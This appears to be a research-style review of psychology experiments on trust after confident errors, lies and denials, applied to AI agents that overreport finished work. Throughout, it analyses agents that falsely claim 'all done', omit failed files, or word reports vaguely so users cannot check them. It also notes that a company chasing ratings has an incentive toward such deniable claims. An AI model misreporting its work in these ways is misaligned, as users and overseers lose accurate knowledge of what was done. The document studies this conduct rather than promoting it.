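An experiment with agents could separate the three sources of lost satisfaction more cleanly. Three groups of users would get the same report, "eight done, two failed". The first group would then have to update the two files themselves, the second would learn that a colleague will do it tomorrow, and the third would learn that a colleague has already done it. The difference in satisfaction between the first two groups would estimate the effect of the extra work, and the difference between the second and third would estimate the effect of leaving the job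 unfinished. Comparing the third group with a fourth, whose agent completed all ten files, would estimate the effect of users' lower opinion of the agent's ability.

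## How confident claims fare once they are shown to be false

An agent that falsely reports "all done" avoids the drop in satisfaction that comes with admitting a failure, but the user may later open the files, find two that it didn't update, and think less of it than if it had told them. Psychologists have studied a similar risk among people, using witnesses, advisers and job candidates who sound confident and turn out to be wrong.

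### The confidence heuristic

People with little other information tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Each time, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

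They did so even though they saw how the stocks turned out. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suggest in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the design made the overconfidence hard to spot. Both advisers predicted the same direction for each stock, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%. Both advisers got the direction right for 18 of 24 stocks, so someone who compared them stock by stock would have found the overconfident one closer to the outcome three times out of four.

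An agent that always reports "all done" could benefit in the same way. Whenever it really has finished, its report looks better than a more cautious agent's "probably done".

Using confidence as a guide can be reasonable, since people who sound sure are often more likely to be right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people assume that confidence signals accuracy until they learn how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, and then judge the person by that match. Both this account and the confidence heuristic predict that a confident source will have an advantage at first. After an error comes to light, the source would keep that advantage if people simply preferred confidence, but not if they judged it by its calibration.

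### Witnesses who made a mistake

*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students in which an error damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had stated the mistaken claim confidently.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants compared the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

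The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it still affected how much people believed the confident witness's account of the accident. If users treat agents similarly, finding that file three is unfinished will make them doubt that the other nine files marked "done" are finished. An agent that had marked file three as uncertain would give them less reason to doubt the rest.

### Advisers with a track record

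Witness studies like these ask people to judge hypothetical testimony, with nothing at stake. In Sah and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, participants could win money for being accurate. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning one of several $100 prizes.

After each guess, participants received a written estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph, and could then revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers. Two claimed to be about 95% confident on average, and two about 30%. At each level of confidence, one adviser got the first five photographs right and the other got all five wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

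Participants later rated how competent, trustworthy, likable, consistent and reliable their adviser was, and how much they had followed the advice. Sah and colleagues averaged these ratings into a credibility score. In a second experiment, they repeated the comparison in a group that received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, second experiment with free feedback |
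|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence helped advisers who were right much less than it hurt those who were wrong. In the first experiment, the gain was 0.33 points and the loss was 0.61, so an adviser who didn't know whether they would be right would benefit from sounding confident only if they had at least a 65% chance of being right. In the second experiment, the gain was 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant, and the loss was 0.59. Taking those averages at face value, the adviser would need about an 81% chance. These thresholds are rough because each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and everyone saw the results.

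Participants thought worse of an adviser who had been confidently wrong than of one who had been hesitantly wrong, but there was no clear sign that they followed the confident one's advice any less. Sah and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. In the first experiment, reliance was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and stated confidence made no significant difference.

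### When checking costs something

A user who delegates ten files doesn't automatically find out which ones are unfinished. The second experiment, with 377 people, included two groups in a similar position. One group received no feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The other could buy feedback on each of five photographs for one lottery ticket per photograph, and each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

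Without feedback, people couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones and relied on confidence instead. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and followed them much more closely (0.93 against 0.60). Their ratings were still somewhat cautious, since a confident adviser whom people knew to be accurate scored 4.41, but they followed the unproven adviser about as closely as the proven one.

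People who had to pay for feedback seldom bought it, and a confident adviser made them even less likely to. Those with a confident adviser bought feedback for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for those with an unsure adviser, and 65% of them never bought any, compared with 47%. People who never bought feedback followed confident advisers about twice as closely as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who bought it followed both about equally. People chose whether to buy, so this comparison doesn't prove that checking made the difference.

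In this group, being confident and wrong did not significantly lower credibility ratings. If users of AI agents behave the same way, a false but confident "all done" is less likely to be caught, because it discourages them from checking the work.

Participants in the experiment may have had less reason to seek feedback than a user has to open a file. The feedback arrived only after they had given a final answer, so it could help only with later photographs, whereas a user who finds an unfinished file can fix it right away.

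### A confident manner

Other research has found little or no penalty for overconfidence even after people learn about it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) summarize three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) on status, the standing a group gives its members. Confident people gained status at first and ended up with no less of it than people who saw themselves accurately, even after others received clear information about their performance.

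Tenney and colleagues noticed that the two lines of research had used different kinds of confidence. The witnesses stated how sure they were, while the people in the status studies mostly conveyed confidence through posture and tone of voice. A listener can check a statement against the facts, but can't easily tell from a loud voice whether someone is 60% or 95% sure, or what exactly they are sure of, so the speaker can later deny having claimed anything.

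Tenney and colleagues recruited 444 people online for a task of identifying emotions from photographs of faces. Each participant had to choose one of two candidates as a partner, and the average of the participant's and partner's scores would determine the participant's chance of winning $50.

Half of the participants read statements from the candidates about a practice round. One candidate was confident of having beaten the vast majority of people, while the other expected to have scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their background. One candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke confidently, and the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

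Participants rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate and trusted him to do well, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Candidate | Before seeing the scores | After seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident statement | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious statement | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident manner | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Cautious manner | 3.07 | 2.45 |

Among those who read the statements, 68% chose the confident candidate before they saw the scores and 40% did afterward. Among those who watched the videos, the share barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A version with 201 people and a different task produced the same pattern.

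The averages only partly support the natural reading that people punish an explicit false claim more than a false impression. The two confident candidates ended with almost the same average, at 2.80 and 2.82. The one who had made the explicit claim fell slightly further, but the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.054).

The cautious candidates differed more. The one who said he expected a low score lost nothing when the score was low, while the one who merely seemed timid lost 0.62 points. This gap accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the written and video results, and about 70% in the repeat. Much of the advantage of candor therefore came from making an accurate prediction that people could check.

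The videos differed from the written statements in more than deniability. The candidates in the videos never mentioned the practice round, so the confident one hadn't misreported his score. In a later experiment, Tenney and colleagues clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to the candidate's performance. Nonverbal overconfidence then did hurt the candidate, which suggests that deniability matters more than whether people express confidence in words.

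Deniability may therefore reconcile much of the conflicting evidence, but it doesn't explain why Price and Stone's students kept preferring an adviser who had put numbers on his confidence. Sah and colleagues offer other possible reasons, including that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake.

### Checkable and deniable claims in an agent's report

These experiments all tested how people judge other people, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference. Users might pay less attention to a confident tone if an agent uses it in every report. They might also find a false claim harder to excuse from a program, because they expect it to be right about whether it changed a file. But Sah and colleagues' advisers communicated only in short written messages, much as an agent does when it reports on its work.

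A written report has no posture or tone of voice, but its wording can still leave room for denial. Tenney and colleagues cite work on indirect speech by Pinker and colleagues, who give the example of a driver asking a police officer whether there is "some way we can take care of the ticket". The driver can later deny having offered a bribe. Other wording makes denial harder. In a university release republished by Medical Xpress (2018), Nathan Meikle discusses a prediction that a war would be a "cakewalk". He says predictions normally leave some room for excuses, but that word leaves virtually none once people have died.

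An agent's claims about finished work vary in the same way.

| Report | How the user could check it | What the agent could still deny |
|---|---|---|
| "All ten files are updated" | Open the files | Very little |
| "All tests pass" | Run the tests | That the tests cover everything that matters |
| "This should work well" | Try it and see | That it promised any particular result |
| "The code is now more robust" | No agreed test | Almost everything |

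If an agent writes "all tests pass" and the user runs them and finds that three fail, the statement was false when the agent wrote it. If another agent writes "this should work well" and the program crashes, the user may be just as annoyed but can't point to a specific false statement, because "should" makes it a prediction and "well" sets no standard. The experiments with candidates suggest that the second agent would keep more of its reputation, even if both had done equally bad work.

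Users may also not check a claim even when they can, and a user who opens only one of the ten files will probably see nothing wrong. A false report has consequences for the agent only if the claim is specific and the check is quick and easy enough for people to do. "All tests pass" meets both conditions when running the tests takes one command and a few seconds, but it may not when the tests take hours.

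This creates a poor incentive for a company that wants high user ratings. The company could reduce the penalty for false claims by making its agents more accurate or by making their claims vaguer. An agent that reports "I've gone through the files and everything should be in good shape" risks less blame than one that reports "all ten files are updated". The user still doesn't know about the two failures and now has no definite claim to check.

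Candor can also lose its benefit when it is vague. "You may want to double-check this" expresses doubt but fits any outcome, so a user who later finds two unfinished files has little reason to credit the agent for the warning. "Eight done, two failed", with the names of the two files, is a claim the user can confirm by opening them. If people treat agents as they treated the candidates, the specific report should protect an agent's reputation better, because only the candidate who stated his low expectations kept his rating after the bad news.

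## Why a false report can cost more trust than a failure

A user who reads "all done" and later finds two unfinished files learns that the agent failed and that its report was false. The false report may damage trust more than the failure does, because people judge a single lie differently from a single mistake.

### Diagnostic evidence

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) use Reeder and Brewer's 1979 theory to explain why mistakes and lies differ in how diagnostic they are.

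According to the theory, people believe that someone with high ability can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while someone with low ability can't perform above their level. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of ability and one failure as only weak evidence against it. They judge honesty the opposite way, because they believe that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person will behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching. So to them, one honest act is weak evidence of honesty, and one dishonest act is strong evidence against it.

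In the ten-file job, the theory implies that a user who reads "eight done, two failed" can easily keep believing the agent is capable, since capable agents sometimes fail. A user who discovers that "all done" was false will find it harder to keep believing the agent reports honestly.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how large the difference might be. Suppose a user thinks an agent has a 90% chance of being capable and, independently, a 90% chance of being an honest reporter. Capable agents fail 10% of tasks and weak ones fail 30%. When a task fails, honest reporters still claim success 2% of the time, perhaps because of a logging error, and careless reporters do so 30% of the time.

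Among 1,000 agents like this, 900 are able and 90 of those fail the task. Another 100 are weak and 30 of those fail. So 90 of the 120 agents that fail are able, and one failure lowers the chance that the agent is able from 0.9 to 0.75:

(0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.75

The same calculation for an overclaim lowers the chance that the agent reports honestly from 0.9 to 0.375:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.375

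An overclaim also reveals a failure, so the user who discovers one has to revise both estimates.

| The user's estimate | Before the task | After an admitted failure | After a discovered overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is able | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance that it reports honestly | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.375 |
| Chance that it would report its next failure as a success | 5% | 4% | 20% |

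The admission makes the user only slightly more confident that the agent is honest, because careless reporters also admit 70% of their failures. This fits the theory's claim that one honest act counts for little.

After the overclaim, the agent should still complete about 85% of its tasks, so only about 3% of its success reports would be false, compared with less than 1% before. A user who rejected every later success report would be overreacting, at least with these numbers.

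How much a failure or an overclaim lowers the estimate depends on how many times more often bad agents do it than good ones. In the example, weak agents fail three times as often as able ones, while careless reporters overclaim 15 times as often as honest ones. If finished work were so hard to check that honest reporters falsely claimed success 10% of the time, the second ratio would also fall to three, and an overclaim would leave the estimate of honesty at 0.75.

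A failure can also be more damaging than an overclaim. On an easy task that able agents fail 1% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, one admitted failure lowers the estimate of ability to 0.23. On a hard task that able agents fail half the time and weak ones 98% of the time, the estimate falls only to 0.82. The theory's prediction therefore depends on which rates people assume, and users may assume different rates for software than for people.

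### Apologies and denials after a tax error

Kim and colleagues tested what the theory implies about responding to an accusation. In their first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), while others heard that she had done it on purpose (an integrity violation).

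The applicant then either apologized, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. The students rated her competence and integrity on seven-point scales and said how likely they were to hire her.

The second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board. After watching the interview, the students read that the board had found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The averages for perceived integrity in both experiments were:

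| Accusation | Response | No ruling | Found guilty | Found innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

When there was no ruling, apologizing worked better for the competence violation and denying worked better for the integrity violation. The students' ratings of how likely they were to hire her followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. How competent they thought she was hardly depended on her response.

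Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing out that an apology both confirms guilt and signals an intention to do better. Confirming guilt does little damage to trust after a competence violation, because a capable person can make a mistake and people can believe she will do better next time. It does a lot of damage after an integrity violation, because people think only a dishonest person would have done it, and later good behavior won't easily change their minds. A denial gives up the promise of improvement but leaves some doubt about guilt, and that doubt helps more when the accusation is dishonesty.

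The ruling didn't remove the difference between the two kinds of violation, as it should have if the responses had affected trust only by changing how guilty the applicant seemed. This supports the idea that people also took the apology as a sign of future conduct.

The initial damage fits the theory less well. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked 71 other students to rate the applicant before and after the accusation, without hearing her response. The competence accusation lowered perceived competence from 5.64 to 2.68, and the integrity accusation lowered perceived integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. Both fell by about three points, so these students didn't treat the competence accusation as weak evidence. One reason may be that the recruiter attributed the single error to a lack of knowledge rather than only mentioning it.

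In the first experiment, trust recovered more after an apology from the applicant who hadn't known the rules than after one from the applicant who had cheated. The first applicant's perceived competence stood at 4.56, nearly two thirds of the way back to its level in the pilot, while the second's perceived integrity recovered only about a fifth of the way. This comparison is rough because it involves different groups of students.

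### When a false denial comes to light

An AI system caught overclaiming is most like the applicant who hadn't known the rules, denied the error and was then found guilty. She made a mistake that reflected on her competence, then made a false statement about it. A system that admits failure is most like the applicant who made the same mistake but apologized.

After the guilty ruling, students rated the applicant who denied the error almost as competent as the one who apologized (4.10 against 4.30). But they rated the applicant who denied it about two points lower on integrity (2.62 against 4.60) and were much less inclined to hire her (2.85 against 4.21). Her integrity rating was about the same as that of an applicant who had cheated on purpose and apologized (2.63), so falsely denying an honest mistake seems to have made her look as dishonest as someone who had cheated.

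Students already rated the integrity of the applicant who had cheated on purpose as low, so her false denial did little further damage to it. Kim and colleagues worry that this gives guilty people too little reason to confess. However, students were less inclined to hire her after the denial than if she had apologized (2.82 against 4.07).

When the board found the applicant innocent of the competence violation, apologizing for it had not hurt her (5.34, against 5.07 for denying it). People who value such apologies might also forgive an agent that reports failures it didn't have, even though those reports waste their time.

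The comparison with an overclaim has limits. The applicant was responding to an accusation, whereas an agent reports "all done" before anyone has accused it. Her denial also blamed her former colleagues, which may have made it look worse than a plain false statement. And the ruling mentioned "evidence of malfeasance", which suggests deliberate wrongdoing, even when she was accused only of not knowing the rules. Students may have found the phrase easier to overlook if she had already apologized for a mistake.

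### Declining to confirm or deny

An agent might avoid both admitting a failure and making a false claim by reporting the eight files it updated and not mentioning the two it didn't. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) studied a similar response to accusations, which they call reticence. The accused person says they can't or won't confirm or deny what happened.

They repeated the accountant experiment with 102 graduate students and added a third response, in which the applicant said the matter was complex and should stay confidential. In another experiment, 241 students in Singapore followed news reports about a chief executive who had persuaded employees to take a pay cut by promising to take one himself. Anonymous sources then alleged that he had received the money anyway. Depending on the version, he had either known when he made the promise that he couldn't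 give up the pay or misunderstood his contract. The table shows average ratings of perceived integrity.

| Accusation | Apology | Denial | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant did not know the rules | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Executive did not know his contract | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Applicant broke the rules on purpose | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Executive made a promise he knew was false | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

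After competence violations, people who declined to answer were trusted significantly less than people who apologized, and no more than people who denied the accusation. After integrity violations, the applicant who declined to answer was rated between the applicants who apologized and denied, but the executive's ratings did not differ significantly between declining to answer and denial.

Ferrin and colleagues suggest that people tend to believe an accusation as soon as they understand it and need a reason to stop believing it. Declining to answer doesn't give them that reason. The executive's refusal seemed fairly legitimate, but that didn't help much. Its median legitimacy rating was 4.33 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint meant "not sure".

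This suggests that if a user already suspects an agent failed on two files, a vague answer will earn less trust than an admission. It doesn't show what happens when a report omits the failures. Someone who says "I can't comment" reveals that there is something they aren't discussing, but a user who reads "I updated the files you asked for" may not realize that anything is missing, so the omission works more like an undiscovered overclaim.

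### Denial when the evidence is strong

The board ruling in Kim and colleagues' study left no doubt about guilt. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) studied what happens when the evidence is strong but leaves some room for doubt. They asked 282 students at a Swedish university to read news articles about a fictional energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In one version, the claims were unproven and the supposed recipients had denied them. In the other, hidden-camera footage showed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The company then either apologized or denied everything.

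In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, the researchers expected the apology to work better when there was footage, but the denial still led to higher ratings of integrity (3.16 against 2.43) and benevolence (3.11 against 2.79). The denial made no significant difference to perceived ability or to how willing people were to trust the company.

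One likely reason is that the students weren't fully convinced. They rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7, and Fuoli and colleagues say a rating of about 6 would have meant the students found it conclusive. In the accountant experiment, where the ruling settled the matter, denying deliberate wrongdoing no longer gave a clear advantage in perceived integrity. A denial therefore seems to help as long as people can still believe it. Fuoli and colleagues measured only the immediate reaction, so their results don't show what would have happened if a court had later convicted the company.

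When a user finds a file unchanged after an agent said "all done", that is close to a board ruling, while a crash after a vaguer claim such as "the code is now more robust" is closer to the hidden-camera footage.

### The prediction for AI agents

Together, the theory and these experiments suggest that an admitted failure will lower users' opinion of an agent's ability but leave their trust in its reports roughly unchanged, while a discovered overclaim will lower both.

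A user who doubts only the agent's ability can give it easier files without having to check the ones it marks as done.

An experimenter could test the prediction by asking users separately about the agent's work and its reports after each kind of report. The experiments so far all involved judgments of people or companies, so they don't show whether users also judge a machine's honesty, which is a question for research on robots and automation.

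### How the prediction could fail

Users might read the overclaim as just another error. In the accountant experiment, the incorrect tax return was the same in every version, but students rated the integrity of an applicant who apologized for it at 2.73 when told the error was deliberate and 5.32 when told it came from ignorance. An agent's user usually has no such explanation. A false "all done" could come from a program that misrepresented its work, never checked it, or checked it and got the wrong result. A user who assumes the last may regard the overclaim as a competence violation.

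The user would still have good reason to trust the agent's reports less. In the worked example, the chance that the agent would report its next failure as a success rises to 20% whether the careless reporters are deceitful or just bad at checking. But if people treat agents as they treated the accountant, admitting to an overclaim would help when users see the overclaim as a mistake and could backfire when they see it as a lie.

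People may also not expect perfect honesty. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* qualifies the theory by looking at people with moderate rather than extreme traits. As its title suggests, people expect someone who is moderately fair to sometimes behave unfairly. A user who thinks an agent is mostly honest might therefore be less shocked by one false report than the theory implies.

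Admitting a failure might also reduce trust in the agent's honesty somewhat. In the pilot study, the accusation that the applicant didn't know the tax rules lowered her perceived integrity from 5.32 to 3.51. Kim and colleagues think this may have happened because the video stopped before she could respond, leaving students to wonder what else would come out. In the main experiment, the applicant who apologized for the same error scored 5.32 on integrity, matching the pilot score from before the accusation. An agent that reports its own failure may avoid this loss because the user learns of the failure and the admission at the same time.

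Although one failure may be weak evidence about ability, several together are stronger evidence. With the rates in the worked example, a second failure in a row lowers the chance that the agent is able from 0.75 to 0.5, and a third lowers it to 0.25. By then, the user has more reason to doubt the ability of an agent that admitted all three failures than to doubt the honesty of one caught in a single overclaim.

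## Whether people hold machines to standards of honesty

The idea that a discovered overclaim reduces trust more than an admitted failure depends on the assumption that people judge a machine's honesty as well as its ability. A user who reads "all done" and later finds two unfinished files could conclude that the agent deceived them. But they could also conclude that its reporting is faulty, or that the company behind it designed it to sound successful.

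All three conclusions give the user a reason to check the agent's next report, but they lead to different behavior after that. A user who blames a fault might trust the agent again after an update. A user who blames the company might also distrust its other products. A user who thinks the agent itself is dishonest might doubt everything it says, including its apology.

Researchers have studied people's reactions mainly with robots and simulated assistants that broke a promise, made a mistake or put someone else's interests ahead of the user's.

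### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don’t Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Each player shot asteroids for points over ten one-minute rounds. In some rounds, a player received a power-up and could use it either to score points for every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

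Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but then did during the round. It told half of the participants that it had hit the wrong button, and celebrated with the other half by saying "Yes! You're immobilized!" The first response made the broken promise look like a competence violation, and the second made it look like an integrity violation. After the round, Echo either apologized or denied pushing the button.

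The researchers recorded whether participants froze Echo when they got their own power-up in the next round. After the game, participants rated their trust in Echo and how strongly they agreed that it had lied to them, both on seven-point scales.

| What Echo did after breaking its promise | Participants who froze Echo in the next round | Trust in Echo | "Echo lied to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed the wrong button, then apologized | 14.3% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
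| Blamed the wrong button, then denied it | 28.6% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Celebrated, then apologized | 30.0% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60.0% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The two approximate averages follow from other figures that Sebo and colleagues report.

Participants were more likely to freeze Echo if it had celebrated, and also if it had denied what it did. Freezing Echo earned them about 58 points on average, and the other power-up about 90, so participants who retaliated tended to earn fewer points. One participant wrote of wanting to get Echo back "for lying to me". People don't usually give up points to punish a faulty tool, so the retaliation looks like moral judgment.

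But celebrating is also rude, and because all 82 participants experienced the same broken promise, those who retaliated more may have been reacting to the gloating. The difference had also gone by the two later power-ups, when participants froze Echo about 19% of the time if it had celebrated and 21% if it had blamed the wrong button. When asked what had influenced their choices, most participants mentioned strategy, whether or not they had frozen Echo.

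The trust ratings partly match those in the accountant experiment by Kim and colleagues. An apology led to significantly more trust than a denial when Echo had blamed the wrong button. When it had celebrated, a denial led to slightly more trust than an apology, but the difference was not significant.

The ratings of whether Echo lied are harder to explain. Participants agreed less strongly that Echo had lied when it celebrated freezing the participant and then denied having done it than when it celebrated and then apologized, even though the denial contradicted the celebration. The wording may be responsible. The apology included "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", which confirmed that Echo had broken its word. The denial ended with "I don't know how that happened", which some participants may have taken as a sign of a malfunction, though the experiment did not ask them.

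Participants also tended to agree that Echo had lied when it apologized and said it had pressed the wrong button. Either they didn't believe the excuse, or they used "lied" for any broken promise, even an accidental one. People who say a machine lied to them may not mean that it intended to deceive them.

People who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied also trusted it less (a correlation of −0.56). Believing that it had lied could have reduced their trust, but people who already disliked Echo may also have been more willing to call it a liar.

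Twenty participants said they had promised not to freeze Echo in return, and 90% of them never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Among the rest, 51.6% never froze it. People who make promises to a robot may be more trusting or less competitive than others, as Sebo and colleagues also suggest, so the promise may have had little effect. Still, the result shows that some people take an agreement with a machine seriously.

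### A taxi dispatcher that favored the company

Echo had a body and a voice, which may encourage people to treat it as a person. *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) used a system that communicated only through written messages, as most AI agents do.

His 65 participants were students who played drivers for a ride-hailing company called RideAway. They had ten seconds to choose each customer, with help from an automated assistant named TED that listed customers by distance and estimated fares. TED failed 40 times in each of two blocks of 200 trials, and each failure cost the participant a fare.

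In one block, TED's messages attributed the failures to a lack of competence, such as failing to detect a traffic jam. In the other, the messages attributed them to TED's priorities, such as helping RideAway's reputation by sending a taxi with a better rating. About half of the participants always received an apology with the explanation, and the others always received a denial ("It was not my fault!"). After each block, participants rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 100.

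| TED's response | Trust after competence failures | Trust after integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

When TED apologized, participants trusted it about eight points less if it had failed them on purpose. They lost the fare either way, so they must have been reacting to the reason for the failure. When TED denied responsibility, whether it had failed on purpose made no significant difference to their trust.

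The denials also gave participants someone else to blame. One message said that RideAway had required TED to send a driver with a better safety record. A participant who believed this could blame the company and keep trusting TED, and trust was highest in this condition. Quinn asked participants how much they blamed themselves, TED and other factors. Those who received denials blamed other factors more than those who received apologies did (5.40 against 4.00 on a seven-point scale), but "other factors" could mean RideAway, the traffic or the customer.

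Only the first 20 participants answered the questions about blame and rated TED's competence and integrity separately. Their ratings of its integrity hardly differed between the two kinds of failure. Twenty people are too few to rule out a difference, but there is no evidence here that participants trusted TED less after integrity failures because they thought it less principled. They may just have expected an assistant that favored the company to keep costing them fares.

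Quinn describes the results as trust repair, but he measured trust only at the end of each block and had no group in which TED failed without responding. So the ratings show which combinations of failure and message left people with more trust, but not how much trust the failures destroyed or how much of it the messages restored.

### Mistakes and choices by humans and robots

If people apply moral standards to machines, they should react to a machine's motives much as they react to a person's. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared these reactions. In a military computer game, 44 students scouted an area for enemy troops, following a virtual partner with an explosives sensor. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the others.

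During each mission, an explosion went off a few meters ahead of the student. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the fastest route to save time, knowing the risk. Every student played two missions and heard one explanation in each. They rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it and again after the explanation. The averages for both kinds of partner combined were:

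| Rating | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Mistake | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Mistake | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Mistake | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner explained that the explosion resulted from a mistake, students almost fully restored their ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity. When the partner explained that it resulted from a choice, they barely changed their integrity ratings and lowered their benevolence ratings further. They did this for both robots and humans. The robot's integrity rating rose from 3.0 to 3.8 when it explained a mistake and stayed at 3.1 when it explained a choice. The human's rose from 3.0 to 3.8 for a mistake and from 3.1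 to 3.3 for a choice.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that people respond to a machine's motives, because it includes a human for comparison. But with only 22 students for each kind of partner, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two partners. Kox and colleagues also note that both were virtual characters who could do little more than give directions, which may have made the human seem less human.

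Before the explanation, students knew only that there had been an explosion. Their ratings of the partner's ability fell by about 1.8 points, and their ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell by less than one. They seem to have assumed that the partner was incapable before they considered that it might have acted deliberately. A user who finds that an AI agent left two files unfinished may likewise first assume a mistake, and suspect dishonesty only after learning more about how the false report came about.

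Some students blamed the equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", as if the robot and its sensors were separate. This might help explain why ratings of ability recovered when the partner admitted that it failed to detect the explosive. Users could divide up an AI agent in a similar way, for example by blaming the tool that logged the files but still trusting the model that wrote the report.

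Other research has found that people judge humans and machines differently. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* measured people's feelings after a human or robot partner let them down. A lack of ability reduced positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while violations of integrity or benevolence reduced them more when the partner was human. Kox and colleagues also cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

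If this applies to AI agents, users would judge an agent more harshly than a human assistant for the two unfinished files and less harshly for the false "all done", though they could still hold the false report against it.

### Moral and performance failures of equal cost

To compare a moral failure with an ordinary one, experimenters have to make sure that both cause about the same amount of damage. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a game designed to control for this. A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets over 10 to 15 rounds. After each round, the person decides whether to add the robot's points to the team's score or discard them, and only then learns what the robot collected.

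| Target | Effect on the team's score | Effect on the robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | None |
| Red circle | −100 | None |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

In one version, the robot sometimes collects red circles, which the researchers expect people to see as poor performance. In the other, it collects pink triangles instead, benefiting itself at the team's expense. The team loses the same number of points in both.

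Someone who cares only about the team's score should add the robot's points whenever they expect more than half of its targets to be gold. A robot that collects six gold stars and four red circles adds 600 − 400 = 200 points, and so does one that collects six gold stars and four pink triangles. If people discard the second robot's points more often, they are reacting to something other than the points it has lost so far.

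Players could be punishing the robot for being selfish or predicting that it will behave worse in future. A player might see red circles as random slips but pink triangles as a strategy that the robot will stick to. Telling players before each round how many gold stars the robot was likely to collect could separate punishment from prediction. If players believed the forecast and still discarded the selfish robot's points more often, prediction couldn't explain the difference.

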